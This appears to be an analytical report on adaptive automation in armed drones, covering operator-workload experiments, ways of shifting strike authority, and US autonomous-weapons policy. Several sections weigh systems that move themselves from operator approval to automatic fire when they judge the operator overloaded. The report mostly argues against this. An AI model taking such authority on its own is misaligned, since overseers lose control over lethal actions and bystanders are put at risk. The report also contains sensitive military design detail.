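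In the second experiment, another 16 people each completed twelve missions under three arrangements. In the manual arrangement, they labelled every target themselves. In the fixed-time arrangement, target-recognition software took over the labelling halfway through the mission. In the adaptive arrangement, the software took over at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four moves so far.

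| Measure | Manual | Fixed-time help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed after the halfway point | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly after the halfway point | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload, as participants rated it from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between manual work and fixed-time help shows that the software was useful. The evidence for adaptation is the further difference between fixed-time and adaptive help, which was statistically significant for map changes and workload but not for the questions. On map changes it amounts to a relative gain of about 35%. (The paper also gives a figure of 54%, which does not fit its own averages.)

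However, the two kinds of help were nearly always identical. Participants noticed so few changes that almost everyone fell below the threshold, so the software came on in all 32 adaptive missions with the harder radio task and in 28 of the 32 with the easier one, at the same moment as under the fixed-time arrangement. The results did not change when the researchers left out the participants who had not needed help. Adaptation therefore can't explain the advantage, which may be due to chance, as is always possible with 16 people, or to something the experiment did not isolate. The experiment provides good evidence for using target-recognition software but only weak evidence for making it adaptive.

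Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that adaptive help brought 13 weaker performers up to the level of three who had done well enough to go without it. Some of this improvement is probably regression to the mean, since people who score badly on four events tend to do better on the next four even without help.

The software in these missions labelled objects for a map that participants then used to choose the best path for a platoon. It never fired a weapon or recommended firing one.

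### Changing when the help arrives

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* summarises a stronger test, a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues that varied when military air traffic controllers could use software that worked out the best descent paths for aircraft. The software was available all the time, only in heavy traffic, or only in light traffic. Pupil and heart measurements indicated that workload was lowest when it was available only in heavy traffic, which suggests that well-timed help was better for controllers than constant help. Because the software's availability depended on traffic, the result supports adapting automation to the situation, but it doesn't show that adapting to measurements of the operator's state would be useful.

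A yoked comparison can test a trigger that does depend on measurements of the operator. One person's brain signals determine when a task switches between manual and automatic control, and a second person gets the same switches at the same times, regardless of their own brain signals, so both get the same amount of help and the same number of interruptions. In one such experiment, people corrected the drift of a marker on a screen. Adaptive switching improved performance and lowered reported workload, at least under some conditions. This design isolates the effect of adaptation much better, but the task was far simpler than supervising armed aircraft.

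In 2007, Wilson and Russell tested physiological triggers in a setting closer to combat, giving adaptive help to operators of simulated uncrewed combat aircraft. Two years later, Parasuraman and colleagues could cite very few other tests of adaptive automation for people supervising uncrewed vehicles. Some tasks in a combat mission are not lethal. For example, software could slow an aircraft to give the operator more time to study a radar image, but success with that kind of help would not justify letting the software fire weapons.

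Because target-recognition software also makes mistakes, De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) studied adaptive help together with imperfect automation, again with people supervising several uncrewed vehicles. The combination matters for weapons because an overloaded operator has little time to catch a wrong label.

### When adaptive help did worse

*Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012) reports much less favourable results. Sixty students operated a simulated ground robot in a Middle Eastern town. They had to steer it along a route, watch its video for armed people, and report changes on a separate map. Twenty-nine students had help from software that drove the robot, and the other 31 had help from a beep that sounded whenever the map changed. The help stayed on throughout some of the 24-minute sessions, and in others it switched on when the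 map task became harder and off when it became easier.

With adaptive driving, students correctly identified 40.8% of the map changes, compared with 43.3% when the software drove all the time. Their heart measurements indicated a higher workload, but their own ratings of effort and mental demand did not differ significantly. With the adaptive beep, students noticed 70% of the changes, compared with 86% when the beep was always on, and their heart measurements indicated a lower workload. Students were slightly better at spotting armed people when the help was adaptive.

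Taylor concludes that adaptive driving automation is clearly detrimental. But the help in this experiment did not respond to the students' state or performance. It followed the scheduled difficulty of the map task after a delay of three minutes, which Taylor included to imitate the time a real system needs to detect overload. Because the difficulty changed every six minutes, the delay largely defeated the purpose:

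| Minutes | Map task | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Easy | Off |
| 3–6 | Hard | Off |
| 6–9 | Hard | On |
| 9–12 | Easy | On |
| 12–15 | Easy | Off |
| 15–18 | Hard | Off |
| 18–21 | Hard | On |
| 21–24 | Easy | On |

The help was on for half of the hard periods and half of the easy ones, so it matched the students' needs no better than a random schedule would. The same was true of sessions that began with the hard version. The adaptive help was also on for only half as long as the constant help, which may be enough to explain the result with the beep. Students with a constant beep noticed 86% of the changes, while the driving group, which never had a beep, noticed 55%. Half a session of each would give about 70%, which is what students with the adaptive beep noticed.

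The experiment therefore shows the problem with late help, but it is a poor test of well-timed help. A system that takes three minutes to respond to a six-minute burst of work loses most of the benefit of adapting, and it still interrupts the operator. Taylor chose a longer delay than physiological measures usually need, so a faster system might do better. But it would have to avoid switching too often, because Rowan found lingering workload after each switch in three experiments with 40 people each.

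Taylor's comparison of the two kinds of help is more convincing. The beep group noticed 78% of the changes overall, compared with 55% for the driving group. *What to Automate* (2013) advises designers to support the mental resources that a task strains. The map strained the students' visual attention, and having software steer a simple route did little to relieve that strain.

The beep group also reported more effort and more time pressure than the driving group. Taylor suggests that the beep alerted people to changes they would otherwise have missed, so they worked harder to respond. A system that rated aids by whether they reduced the operator's workload would have selected the less useful one.

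Students reported armed people by clicking on them, and neither they nor the software could fire.

*Adaptive Attention Allocation Support* (2011) reports an experiment with a system that directed people's attention to information either whenever the task required it or only when the system estimated that they were not already paying attention. The researchers expected people to perform best with the second version, but the overall results did not confirm this. Highly competent participants did trust the system more when its support adapted to them. In a weapon system, more trust without better performance could make outcomes worse.

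### Six drones and a fire button

Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) tested tasks closer to weapon release in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*. Thirty volunteers at a South Korean university each supervised six simulated drones on reconnaissance and strike tasks. When a drone entered a mission zone, the participant searched a photograph for a particular target. In a strike task, they pressed "Fire" if the target was there and "Abort" if not. Each participant received 170 tasks with a conventional control station and 170 with an adaptive one.

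The adaptive station tracked the participant's gaze and used it, along with the time each drone had left in its zone, to highlight the drone that most needed attention. It also displayed countdowns and used a red warning colour when a drone had five seconds or less left.

| Measure | Conventional station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
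| Average time per task | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Fan-out (drones per person) | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The gains in the first two rows each amount to about three tasks out of 170. Participants' pupils were also slightly narrower with the adaptive station, which suggests a lower workload. But pupils respond to light as well, and the two stations used different screen colours.

Lim and colleagues did not test a station with fixed help, so they can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of a better display. Countdowns and colour changes require no knowledge of the operator, and participants rated the colour change on the drone screens as the most helpful feature, well above the gaze-based recommendation. The article also states that the order of the sessions was random, but its description of the procedure puts the conventional station first. If everyone used that station first, practice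 could explain some of the improvement.

For weapons, the main limitation is that the adaptive station only suggested where to look, and the participant pressed the button to fire in both versions. The article also gives a single success rate for reconnaissance and strike tasks together, so firing at a photograph with no target in it counts the same as overlooking something on reconnaissance. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether a lower workload reduced or increased wrongful strikes.

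### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on a much larger system in a much more realistic setting. Its data come from field exercises at US Army urban training sites, part of the OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Over four years, researchers deployed swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground vehicles, which gathered information among buildings that interfered with communications.

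A single swarm commander directed the vehicles through a virtual reality display. According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commander chose a "play", as an American football quarterback does, and made small adjustments to it, while the vehicles handled their own navigation. This allowed one person to supervise far more vehicles than the 12 missiles that the Navy operators managed in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment, where the controller still assigned individual missiles to targets.

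Commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, which involved more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors, and an algorithm estimated their workload from the readings. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the algorithm estimates overall workload and separate components such as visual, cognitive and fine motor workload.

The overall workload estimate crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. In one mission segment, 95% of the estimates were in the normal range, and the longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. This is a good result for directing a swarm, and it is more persuasive than the same result from a laboratory because commanders often worked in difficult temperatures and wind.

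An overload of 3 minutes and 35 seconds is long enough for seven consecutive 30-second veto periods to expire. It could also fall entirely between two of the commanders' ten-minute ratings, so a designer who relied on those ratings alone might miss it. An average workload in the normal range is not very reassuring if attacks tend to come up during the busiest minutes.

The exercises measured workload but did not test workload-adaptive automation. The researchers applied their algorithm to the results to estimate the workload the commander had experienced, and the swarm did not take over more tasks when the estimate rose. The workload figures also don't measure how well an overloaded commander would judge whether to attack someone.

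### From reconnaissance to weapon release

Most of the evidence on adaptive automation for uncrewed vehicles comes from reconnaissance subtasks, in which the software labelled targets, drove a robot, announced changes on a map or highlighted the drone that needed attention. The strike tasks in the South Korean experiment are a partial exception, but the operator always kept control of the fire button. More recent work has not extended the evidence to decisions about whom to attack. The US Army simulator that Vogl, Atchley and colleagues described in November 2025 shifts only routine cockpit tasks.

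These results modestly support one use of adaptive automation in weapon systems. If software takes over routine work when an operator is overloaded, the operator may notice more of what is happening and could use the freed attention to examine a proposed attack. This benefit depends on which tasks the software takes over. Target labelling was a reconnaissance task in the 2009 experiment, but in an armed system the label may largely determine whether the operator approves a strike.

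The results do not support handing weapon release to software. In the reconnaissance experiments, the benefit of automation appeared mainly in the tasks that people still did. If software makes the decision to fire, the operator's improved awareness of the map protects people only if the operator can still use it to stop a mistaken attack.

People may also respond to overload differently when the task is to authorise a weapon. In one experiment, 101 college students supervised four simulated aircraft with help from software whose advice was correct 80% of the time. They had to count symbols in images and decide whether to authorise weapon release against tanks, some hostile and some allied. When the experimenters added more secondary tasks, the students neglected more image tasks and more weapon-release tasks, but the increase was larger for weapon release. They also followed the software's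 advice on weapon release less often, while their use of its advice on images hardly changed. An adaptive system tuned on image analysis could therefore wrongly predict how an overloaded person will behave when deciding whether to fire.

The same experiment compared management by consent with management by exception, keeping the mode fixed during each session. Students neglected more items under management by exception, and their reported workload was no lower. If a similar pattern holds for trained operators, switching to management by exception during overload would increase the number of decisions nobody reviews without reducing the operator's workload.

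A direct test would change the rules for weapon release when operators are overloaded and count the wrongful strikes that follow. It would need many decisions, because serious mistakes should be rare. If an experiment recorded no wrongful strikes in *n* independent decisions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would therefore take around 3,000 decisions with no wrongful strikes. This is feasible in a simulator, since Lim and colleagues presented 5,100 tasks on each control station in ten-minute sessions. Making participants treat the decisions as seriously as real ones would be harder.

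Until someone runs such a test, the advice in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* fits the evidence fairly well. It recommends starting with adaptive systems that leave decision authority with the operator, either by requiring the operator's permission to turn on the automation or by announcing the change so that the operator can override it. With the second option, an overloaded operator may be too busy to override the change. The paper would allow specific responses that protect the crew to start without permission. This exception is easier to defend for a decoy flare than for a missile aimed at a vehicle, since a flare released by mistake is unlikely to kill anyone.

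## Whether the operator or the system may shift engagement authority

Some armed drones can already carry out a whole attack alone, but their users don't let them. One example in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) is Anduril's Altius, which can find, track and strike a target. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether each attack goes ahead. Switching such a weapon from management by consent to management by exception may only take a change of setting.

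Only the operator can change how much engagement authority the weapon has if its automation is adaptable, whereas the weapon's own software can do so if the automation is adaptive. For example, suppose a drone needs approval for every strike but may drop that requirement when its operator is busy. The requirement then lasts only until the drone's software rates the operator as overloaded.

### One attack and four ways to shift

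Suppose an operator supervises four armed drones and must approve every strike. While the operator is studying a blurred image from one drone and two others are waiting for new routes, a missile battery begins to track the fourth. The battery will be ready to launch in about 40 seconds. The threatened drone can turn away and release decoys, or it can fire at the battery. If it promptly switches to management by exception, under which it fires unless the operator vetoes the strike within 20 seconds, it can fire before the battery is ready even if the operator never responds.

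The operator could switch the setting on the spot, but this saves effort only if more strikes will follow, for instance because there are three batteries. For a single strike, an operator who has noticed the battery and has time to change the setting could approve the strike instead. The operator also has to notice the attack, and in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, aircraft waited mostly because the operator had missed their problems.

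Alternatively, the operator could have authorised the switch before takeoff, under a rule that if a listed type of radar tracks a drone in this area before 6 p.m., the drone may fire after 20 seconds unless stopped. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* recommends software that lets operators allocate automation in advance under specified conditions, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did. The switch then takes none of the operator's attention during the attack. However, the drone could fire on the wrong target if circumstances have changed since takeoff, for example if friendly troops captured the battery an hour ago and are testing its radar.

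The system could also propose the switch and wait for the operator to confirm it, but reading the proposal may take as long as approving the strike would have. Alternatively, the system could announce the switch and go ahead unless the operator objects. If the operator has 15 seconds to object and then 20 seconds to veto the strike, the drone can fire after 35 seconds without anyone acting.

The system could shift engagement authority without the operator's approval if it estimates that the operator is overloaded. The display may show the change, but an overloaded operator may not look at it in time.

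| How the shift starts | What happens if the operator notices nothing |
|---|---|
| The operator switches on the spot | No shift and no strike |
| The operator authorised it before takeoff | A strike, if the stated conditions hold |
| The system proposes it and waits | No shift and no strike |
| The system announces it and allows an objection | A strike |
| The system switches alone | A strike |

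In every row, the drone could still turn away and release decoys if its designers let it do so without permission. Among the rows that end in a strike, only advance authorisation guarantees that the operator has considered this kind of attack and set limits on the response.

### The argument for letting the system act first

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer who studies how people and machines share control, has argued that the system sometimes needs the authority to act without waiting for a person. One of his examples is an engine failure late in a takeoff run, when the pilots have a second or two to decide whether to brake or continue. In his analysis, whether the pilots or the computer should have the final say depends on how reliable the warning is and how much time remains.

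For the drones, the argument assumes that overload prevents people from asking for help. This is often true, since nobody can ask for help with an attack they haven't noticed. But an operator too busy to press a help button is also too busy to examine a strike and veto it. The premise therefore supports giving the software work that needs little supervision, such as the two route requests, and counts against relying on a timed veto.

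The argument also assumes that time is short, which is true in the valley. But the battery's radar already provides a clear and immediate signal, and waiting for an estimate of the operator's workload would only add delay. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* also notes that nobody had yet shown physiological measures to be reliable in rugged field conditions. Urgency is therefore a better reason to use a trigger based on the attack than one based on workload.

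A further premise is that delay kills people. This can be true on a ship under missile attack, or when soldiers on the ground depend on the drone for protection. Otherwise, a delay in the valley risks only the drone. Designers should also compare automatic firing with the best harmless response, rather than with doing nothing. Suppose that in 100 such attacks, waiting for the operator would lose 40 drones. Automatic turns and decoys would save 30 of them, and adding automatic fire would save six more but hit the wrong vehicle twice. Designers should then credit automatic fire with saving six drones, not 36, and count one wrongful strike for every three drones it saves.

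The argument for shifting authority to the system when the operator is overloaded also assumes, without saying so, that the software will decide well enough. An overloaded operator may be a poor judge of targets, which lowers the standard the software has to beat, but it doesn't make the software any better at recognising a battery under trees. Inagaki's kind of analysis needs an estimate of how often the operator and the software would each be right in that situation, and no such estimate exists for lethal decisions under overload.

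Automatic ground-collision avoidance seems to be a good precedent for a system that takes control without being asked. US Air Force F-16s have carried it since 2014. The software compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. It rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It has saved at least one pilot who had passed out.

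Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a reasonable precedent for letting the threatened drone turn away by itself, but a poor one for letting it fire. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so the software rarely has to judge whether the pilot would want it to intervene. Terrain is mapped and doesn't move, whereas an enemy can move and use deception. A needless strike may also kill someone, while the most a needless pull-up usually does is spoil a manoeuvre. Finally, the system responds to the aircraft's path and does not estimate the pilot's workload.

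### The argument for leaving the shift to the operator

One reason to leave the shift to the operator is that the operator may not be morally responsible for a strike if the system shifts authority itself. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) includes being able to make the decision and reasonably foresee its consequences among the basic conditions for moral responsibility. An operator who was studying another drone's image when the system shifted authority may meet neither condition. It is fair to hold whoever approved the system responsible instead if that person understood when it would shift authority. But if a learned estimate of the operator's mental state triggers the shift, the person who approved the system may not be able to foresee the strike either.

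Another reason is that people may be unable to predict what a truly adaptive system will do, as Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994. The evidence is mixed, because several simulation studies found that adaptive systems did not harm situation awareness. Much depends on the trigger, since an operator can expect a change when an enemy radar locks on but not when the trigger is the width of their own pupils, which they can hardly track.

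Operators who change a setting themselves are also more likely to know which setting is on. This advantage is limited because people forget their own settings, especially over a long mission. A clear display helps operators keep track of the setting in both adaptive and adaptable systems.

The main argument against letting the operator shift authority is that deciding what to hand over adds to the operator's workload. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed reducing that work by having operators delegate through "plays", ready-made plans like those the swarm commander used in the OFFSET exercises.

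In the valley, the operator could call a play named "scatter". The threatened drone would turn away and release decoys, the others would leave the battery's range, and the software would answer the route requests. No drone would fire without approval. One press would replace perhaps six instructions, but the operator would still have to notice the attack and pick the right play.

A play could also include permission to fire, in which case calling the play shifts engagement authority. An operator under stress may remember the play's name but forget that it includes this permission. Designers could avoid this by making permission to fire a separate command that no play can include.

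Experiments from 2005 gave some preliminary evidence that delegation helps operators supervise several uncrewed vehicles. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* cautions that the benefit might not hold under high workload and stress, which is when the operator in the valley would need it.

### Suggested and forced handovers in an Army simulator

Vogl and colleagues compared the two approaches directly at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, used the four-task cockpit simulator whose overload rule appeared earlier. Each flew four ten-minute sessions, one for every combination of two handover methods and two displays.

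With voluntary handover, a coloured switch signalled each suggested change and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the pilot could neither start nor reverse a change. The opaque display had only the switches, while the transparent display also had a panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds and some control over how the system made its choices. The automation did most tasks with a target reliability of 80%.

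The simulator sometimes froze for questions. These included comprehension questions, such as which tasks the system had automated in the previous round, and projection questions about what would happen next.

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
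| Perception of the current state (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload, as pilots rated it afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload, as the model calculated it | 22.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 26.0 |

Voluntary handover improved comprehension with both displays (p < 0.001). It also improved trust (p = 0.002), in that pilots relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking the tasks it was doing. But pilots who decided for themselves did slightly worse on questions about the simulator's current state, perhaps because the suggestions took some of their attention.

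As designed, the forced system kept calculated workload lower and much steadier than when pilots decided for themselves, with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points compared with about 8. But the pilots' workload ratings after each session were about the same in both conditions, and their ratings during the sessions were slightly higher under forced handover. A shift can therefore reduce calculated workload without the operator noticing any relief.

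The findings about displays are much harder to accept because some contradict the study's averages. Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload (p = 0.002) and worsened multitasking and the monitoring of warning lights. But under the scoring they describe, their averages show better multitasking with the transparent display (0.76 and 0.83, against 0.62 and 0.64) and slightly better monitoring. They also report better projection with opaque displays, although the averages are much better for transparent ones. Their advice to use opaque displays by default therefore deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

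The result for comprehension is more convincing. Pilots under forced handover were worse at knowing what the system had taken over, even though they had only four tasks to follow. This bears directly on weapons, because if the fourth drone switches itself to a timed veto, the operator needs to know that it will now strike unless vetoed in time.

The study has important limits. Its forced method combined two features: the system started the shift, and the pilot couldn't undo it. A forced shift with an override might do better. The workload trigger was calculated from known tasks, so it didn't have the errors of a real detector. The pilots were not under attack, and none of their tasks involved a weapon.

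### Automatic modes that crews select

Air defence crews already control a similar shift. A Patriot crew can choose between an automatic mode and a semi-automatic one, in which an operator approves each engagement. Warship crews switch the Phalanx gun to automatic mode when they expect missiles. The gun then finds, tracks and fires at incoming objects that meet its criteria.

In adaptable automation, the crew chooses a mode according to the threat and their orders, if possible before an engagement begins. The system does not increase its own authority when the crew seems busy. Crew selection does not guarantee good decisions, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed, but it makes clear who chose the mode.

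The method suits a ship or a base better than the drones in the valley, because an air defence crew often has warning of a raid and watches one area of sky. The drone operator is watching four places and may have no warning, so may be too late if choosing a mode on the spot.

### When the operator loses the link

An attack on the drones might begin with jamming that cuts the operator's link to them. The operator could then neither shift engagement authority to the drones nor take it back, so the limits on that authority have to be in the drones' software already.

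American policy used to address this explicitly. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed or degraded, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The January version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), has no such separate rule. It mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure, along with jamming and decoys.

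Other provisions partly have the same effect. By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, with or without a link. Every weapon under the directive must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A drone without a link can't get more input, so it has to end the engagement.

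If the operator approved a strike on the battery just before the jamming began, the drone may therefore complete the strike. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone, could already keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link.

If the operator had not chosen the battery, a semi-autonomous drone would not be allowed to attack it. A drone approved as an autonomous weapon could select and attack the battery itself, as long as it stayed within its limits. The 2023 text does not require that drone to stop just because it loses the link. A commander who wants it to hold fire when jammed has to make that one of the limits.

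The directive does not forbid shifts triggered by workload either. With some exceptions, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Engineers may also have to repeat operational tests of the whole system if they change the possible transitions between operating states. Adding an overload trigger that lets the system switch from operator consent to a timed veto would be such a change.

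One exception to senior review that matters for the valley covers operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. It clearly covers a small interceptor fired at an incoming missile, but it may not cover a strike on the battery, because people are probably operating it. The matching exception for crewed ships and bases is limited to intercepting attacks, but the one for uncrewed vehicles is not.

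These rules may change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. A Senate committee also approved a draft defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. A forced shift that the operator can't undo, like the one in the Army simulator, would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

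### Writing the permission in advance

An operator who cannot be consulted during an attack can make the decision beforehand. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes doing this formally through an advance control directive. The idea is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

Under Devitt's proposal, authorised decision makers would take expert advice and decide, without time pressure, what an autonomous weapon may do. The proposal is meant to address three problems: operations that move too fast for a person to follow, operations so slow that attention fades, and too many systems acting at once. The decision makers would first use simulations, exercises and trials to learn how the weapon behaves. Engineers could slow down a simulated missile defence so that officers can examine every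 decision, or speed up a simulated long undersea patrol so that officers stay alert. The written directive would serve as an explicit contract that investigators could examine after an incident.

The chapter proposes a method and does not prescribe limits for any particular weapon. A directive for the drones in the valley might contain these:

- If a missile battery tracks a drone, the drone turns away and releases decoys at once.
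- The drone may fire at the battery only if the radar is of a listed type, the battery is inside a marked area, and the camera shows no other vehicle within 200 metres.
- The operator has 20 seconds to stop the strike, and the drone holds fire if the link is down.
- The permission ends at 6 p.m. or when the operator withdraws it.

If the battery stands alone in a field, this works fairly well. The drone protects itself while the operator is busy, and there is a record of who accepted the risk of a strike. The directive fails if there is an occupied farmhouse 50 metres away, because its drafters thought of vehicles but forgot buildings. They can add buildings, but it would be harder to add a condition about friendly troops who captured the battery after takeoff, or about a crew trying to surrender, because the software would have to recognise these situations.

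The medical comparison is weak in two ways. Patients accept risks to themselves, but the people in the farmhouse have not accepted any risk. A doctor can also recognise a situation that the patient did not have in mind when agreeing to treatment, whereas software applies the conditions it was given. Devitt recognises that a contract may not fully explain unexpected behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

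Aegis commanders already set rules for automatic action in advance. Devitt's proposal improves on this mainly by requiring rehearsal and a clear record of responsibility. The value of an advance control directive depends on its conditions, but other people can at least read those and object before the mission.

### Whether overload should ever release a weapon

There is a strong case for never letting high workload change the rules for weapon release. How busy the operator is has no bearing on whether a target is a missile battery or a truck, and a busy operator is less able to stop a mistaken strike. Errors in detecting workload would also change the rules at times when the operator was not overloaded.

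An enemy could also exploit the trigger by sending a dozen cheap decoys toward the drones. This could overload the operator and switch the drones to automatic fire, perhaps near a village where a wrongful strike would be useful propaganda. The software can respond to overload more safely by taking over routine work, passing a drone to another operator, or moving the drones out of range. It can also make the firing rules stricter, for example by suspending timed vetoes while the operator is overloaded.

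The case against a complete exclusion is that overloaded operators working under management by consent may approve whatever appears on the screen. A person would then still approve each engagement, but with little judgment, and software might make fewer mistakes alone. Nobody has shown this by counting wrongful strikes under both arrangements, and a designer who believes it should have to produce that evidence.

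A better objection concerns the defence of ships and bases, where holding fire may kill the crew. The exclusion does not leave the crew defenceless, because an incoming missile can trigger automatic fire without any measure of workload. But a trigger based only on the missile removes human approval even from crews who are coping well. The exclusion would forbid a combined trigger, which would leave more decisions to people by allowing automatic fire only if a missile was approaching and the crew was overloaded.

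The combined trigger could be worth allowing for intercepting missiles, if detectors prove reliable in the field and a missed overload does not leave the crew unprotected. That reasoning does not apply to the drones in the valley, because they have nobody aboard and can turn away from the battery and return when the operator has time to look at it.

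## How national military policy defines an autonomous weapon

American policy can classify the same drones differently depending on their settings, even when they attack the same battery with the same missiles. If an operator has to approve every strike, the drones are semi-autonomous and need no special approval. If they may fire after a 20-second warning, they are autonomous and may need approval from three senior officials.

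### Three categories and one dividing line

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023 with a version that has three categories:

- *Semi-autonomous*: once activated, the weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
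- *Autonomous*: once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- *Operator-supervised autonomous*: an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous, so the one main distinction is between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and it depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may do nearly everything else. For example, it may find a missile truck, track it, label it a launcher, alert the operator, time the shot and steer the missile, provided that the operator decides to attack that truck.

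Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that "select" can mean choosing a category of target or finding a particular member of that category. The directive uses the narrower meaning and defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group. An officer who orders a drone to attack any launcher in the valley has therefore not selected a target, and the drone is autonomous.

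The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, and the 2023 version uses only "operator". Sari notes that the change makes no difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. The CAPTOR mine, for example, fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the policy would not cover it.

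### Where the loop terms fail to match

Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. That leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody can stop.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" suggest more human control than the directive requires. An operator "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon must select the target but need not approve the attack as it happens. The selection may come perhaps several minutes earlier, and the operator may have no way to call the weapon back. An operator "on the loop" must be able to intervene before damage reaches an unacceptable level but need not have a veto over each shot. A crew that stops an air defence battery after its first mistaken shot might meet this requirement, depending on what the shot hit.

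"Out of the loop" is also a poor match. One definition that DiNapoli quotes covers robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Hardly any weapon would meet this definition, since even a Harpy's crew chooses where the weapon searches for targets.

Officials also mix the two vocabularies. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, and in its usual sense the claim is wrong, because the directive explains how a weapon that selects its own targets can be approved.

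### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates.

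The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. A ship's captain can exercise judgment by deciding when to put the Phalanx gun in automatic mode and what it may fire at. This flexibility is reasonable, since a single rule for a ship under missile attack and a drone over a village would probably be wrong for one of them. But it also lets the officials who apply the standard decide how strict it is.

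The directive requires the display to show clearly which actions the operator must perform, which the weapon will perform, and the weapon's status. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version added a requirement that the relevant personnel be able to understand and audit the technology. Scharre (2023) connects this addition with the rise of deep learning, a type of AI whose workings are often hard to explain.

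### Which weapons need senior review

The category alone does not determine whether senior officials review a weapon. Its purpose and its targets also matter.

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no intended autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, intercepting urgent or massed attacks on bases or vehicles with people in them, and engaging only equipment | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles, and engaging only equipment | No |
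| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, before development, they check whether the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, before fielding, they want evidence that trained operators can use the weapon properly and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

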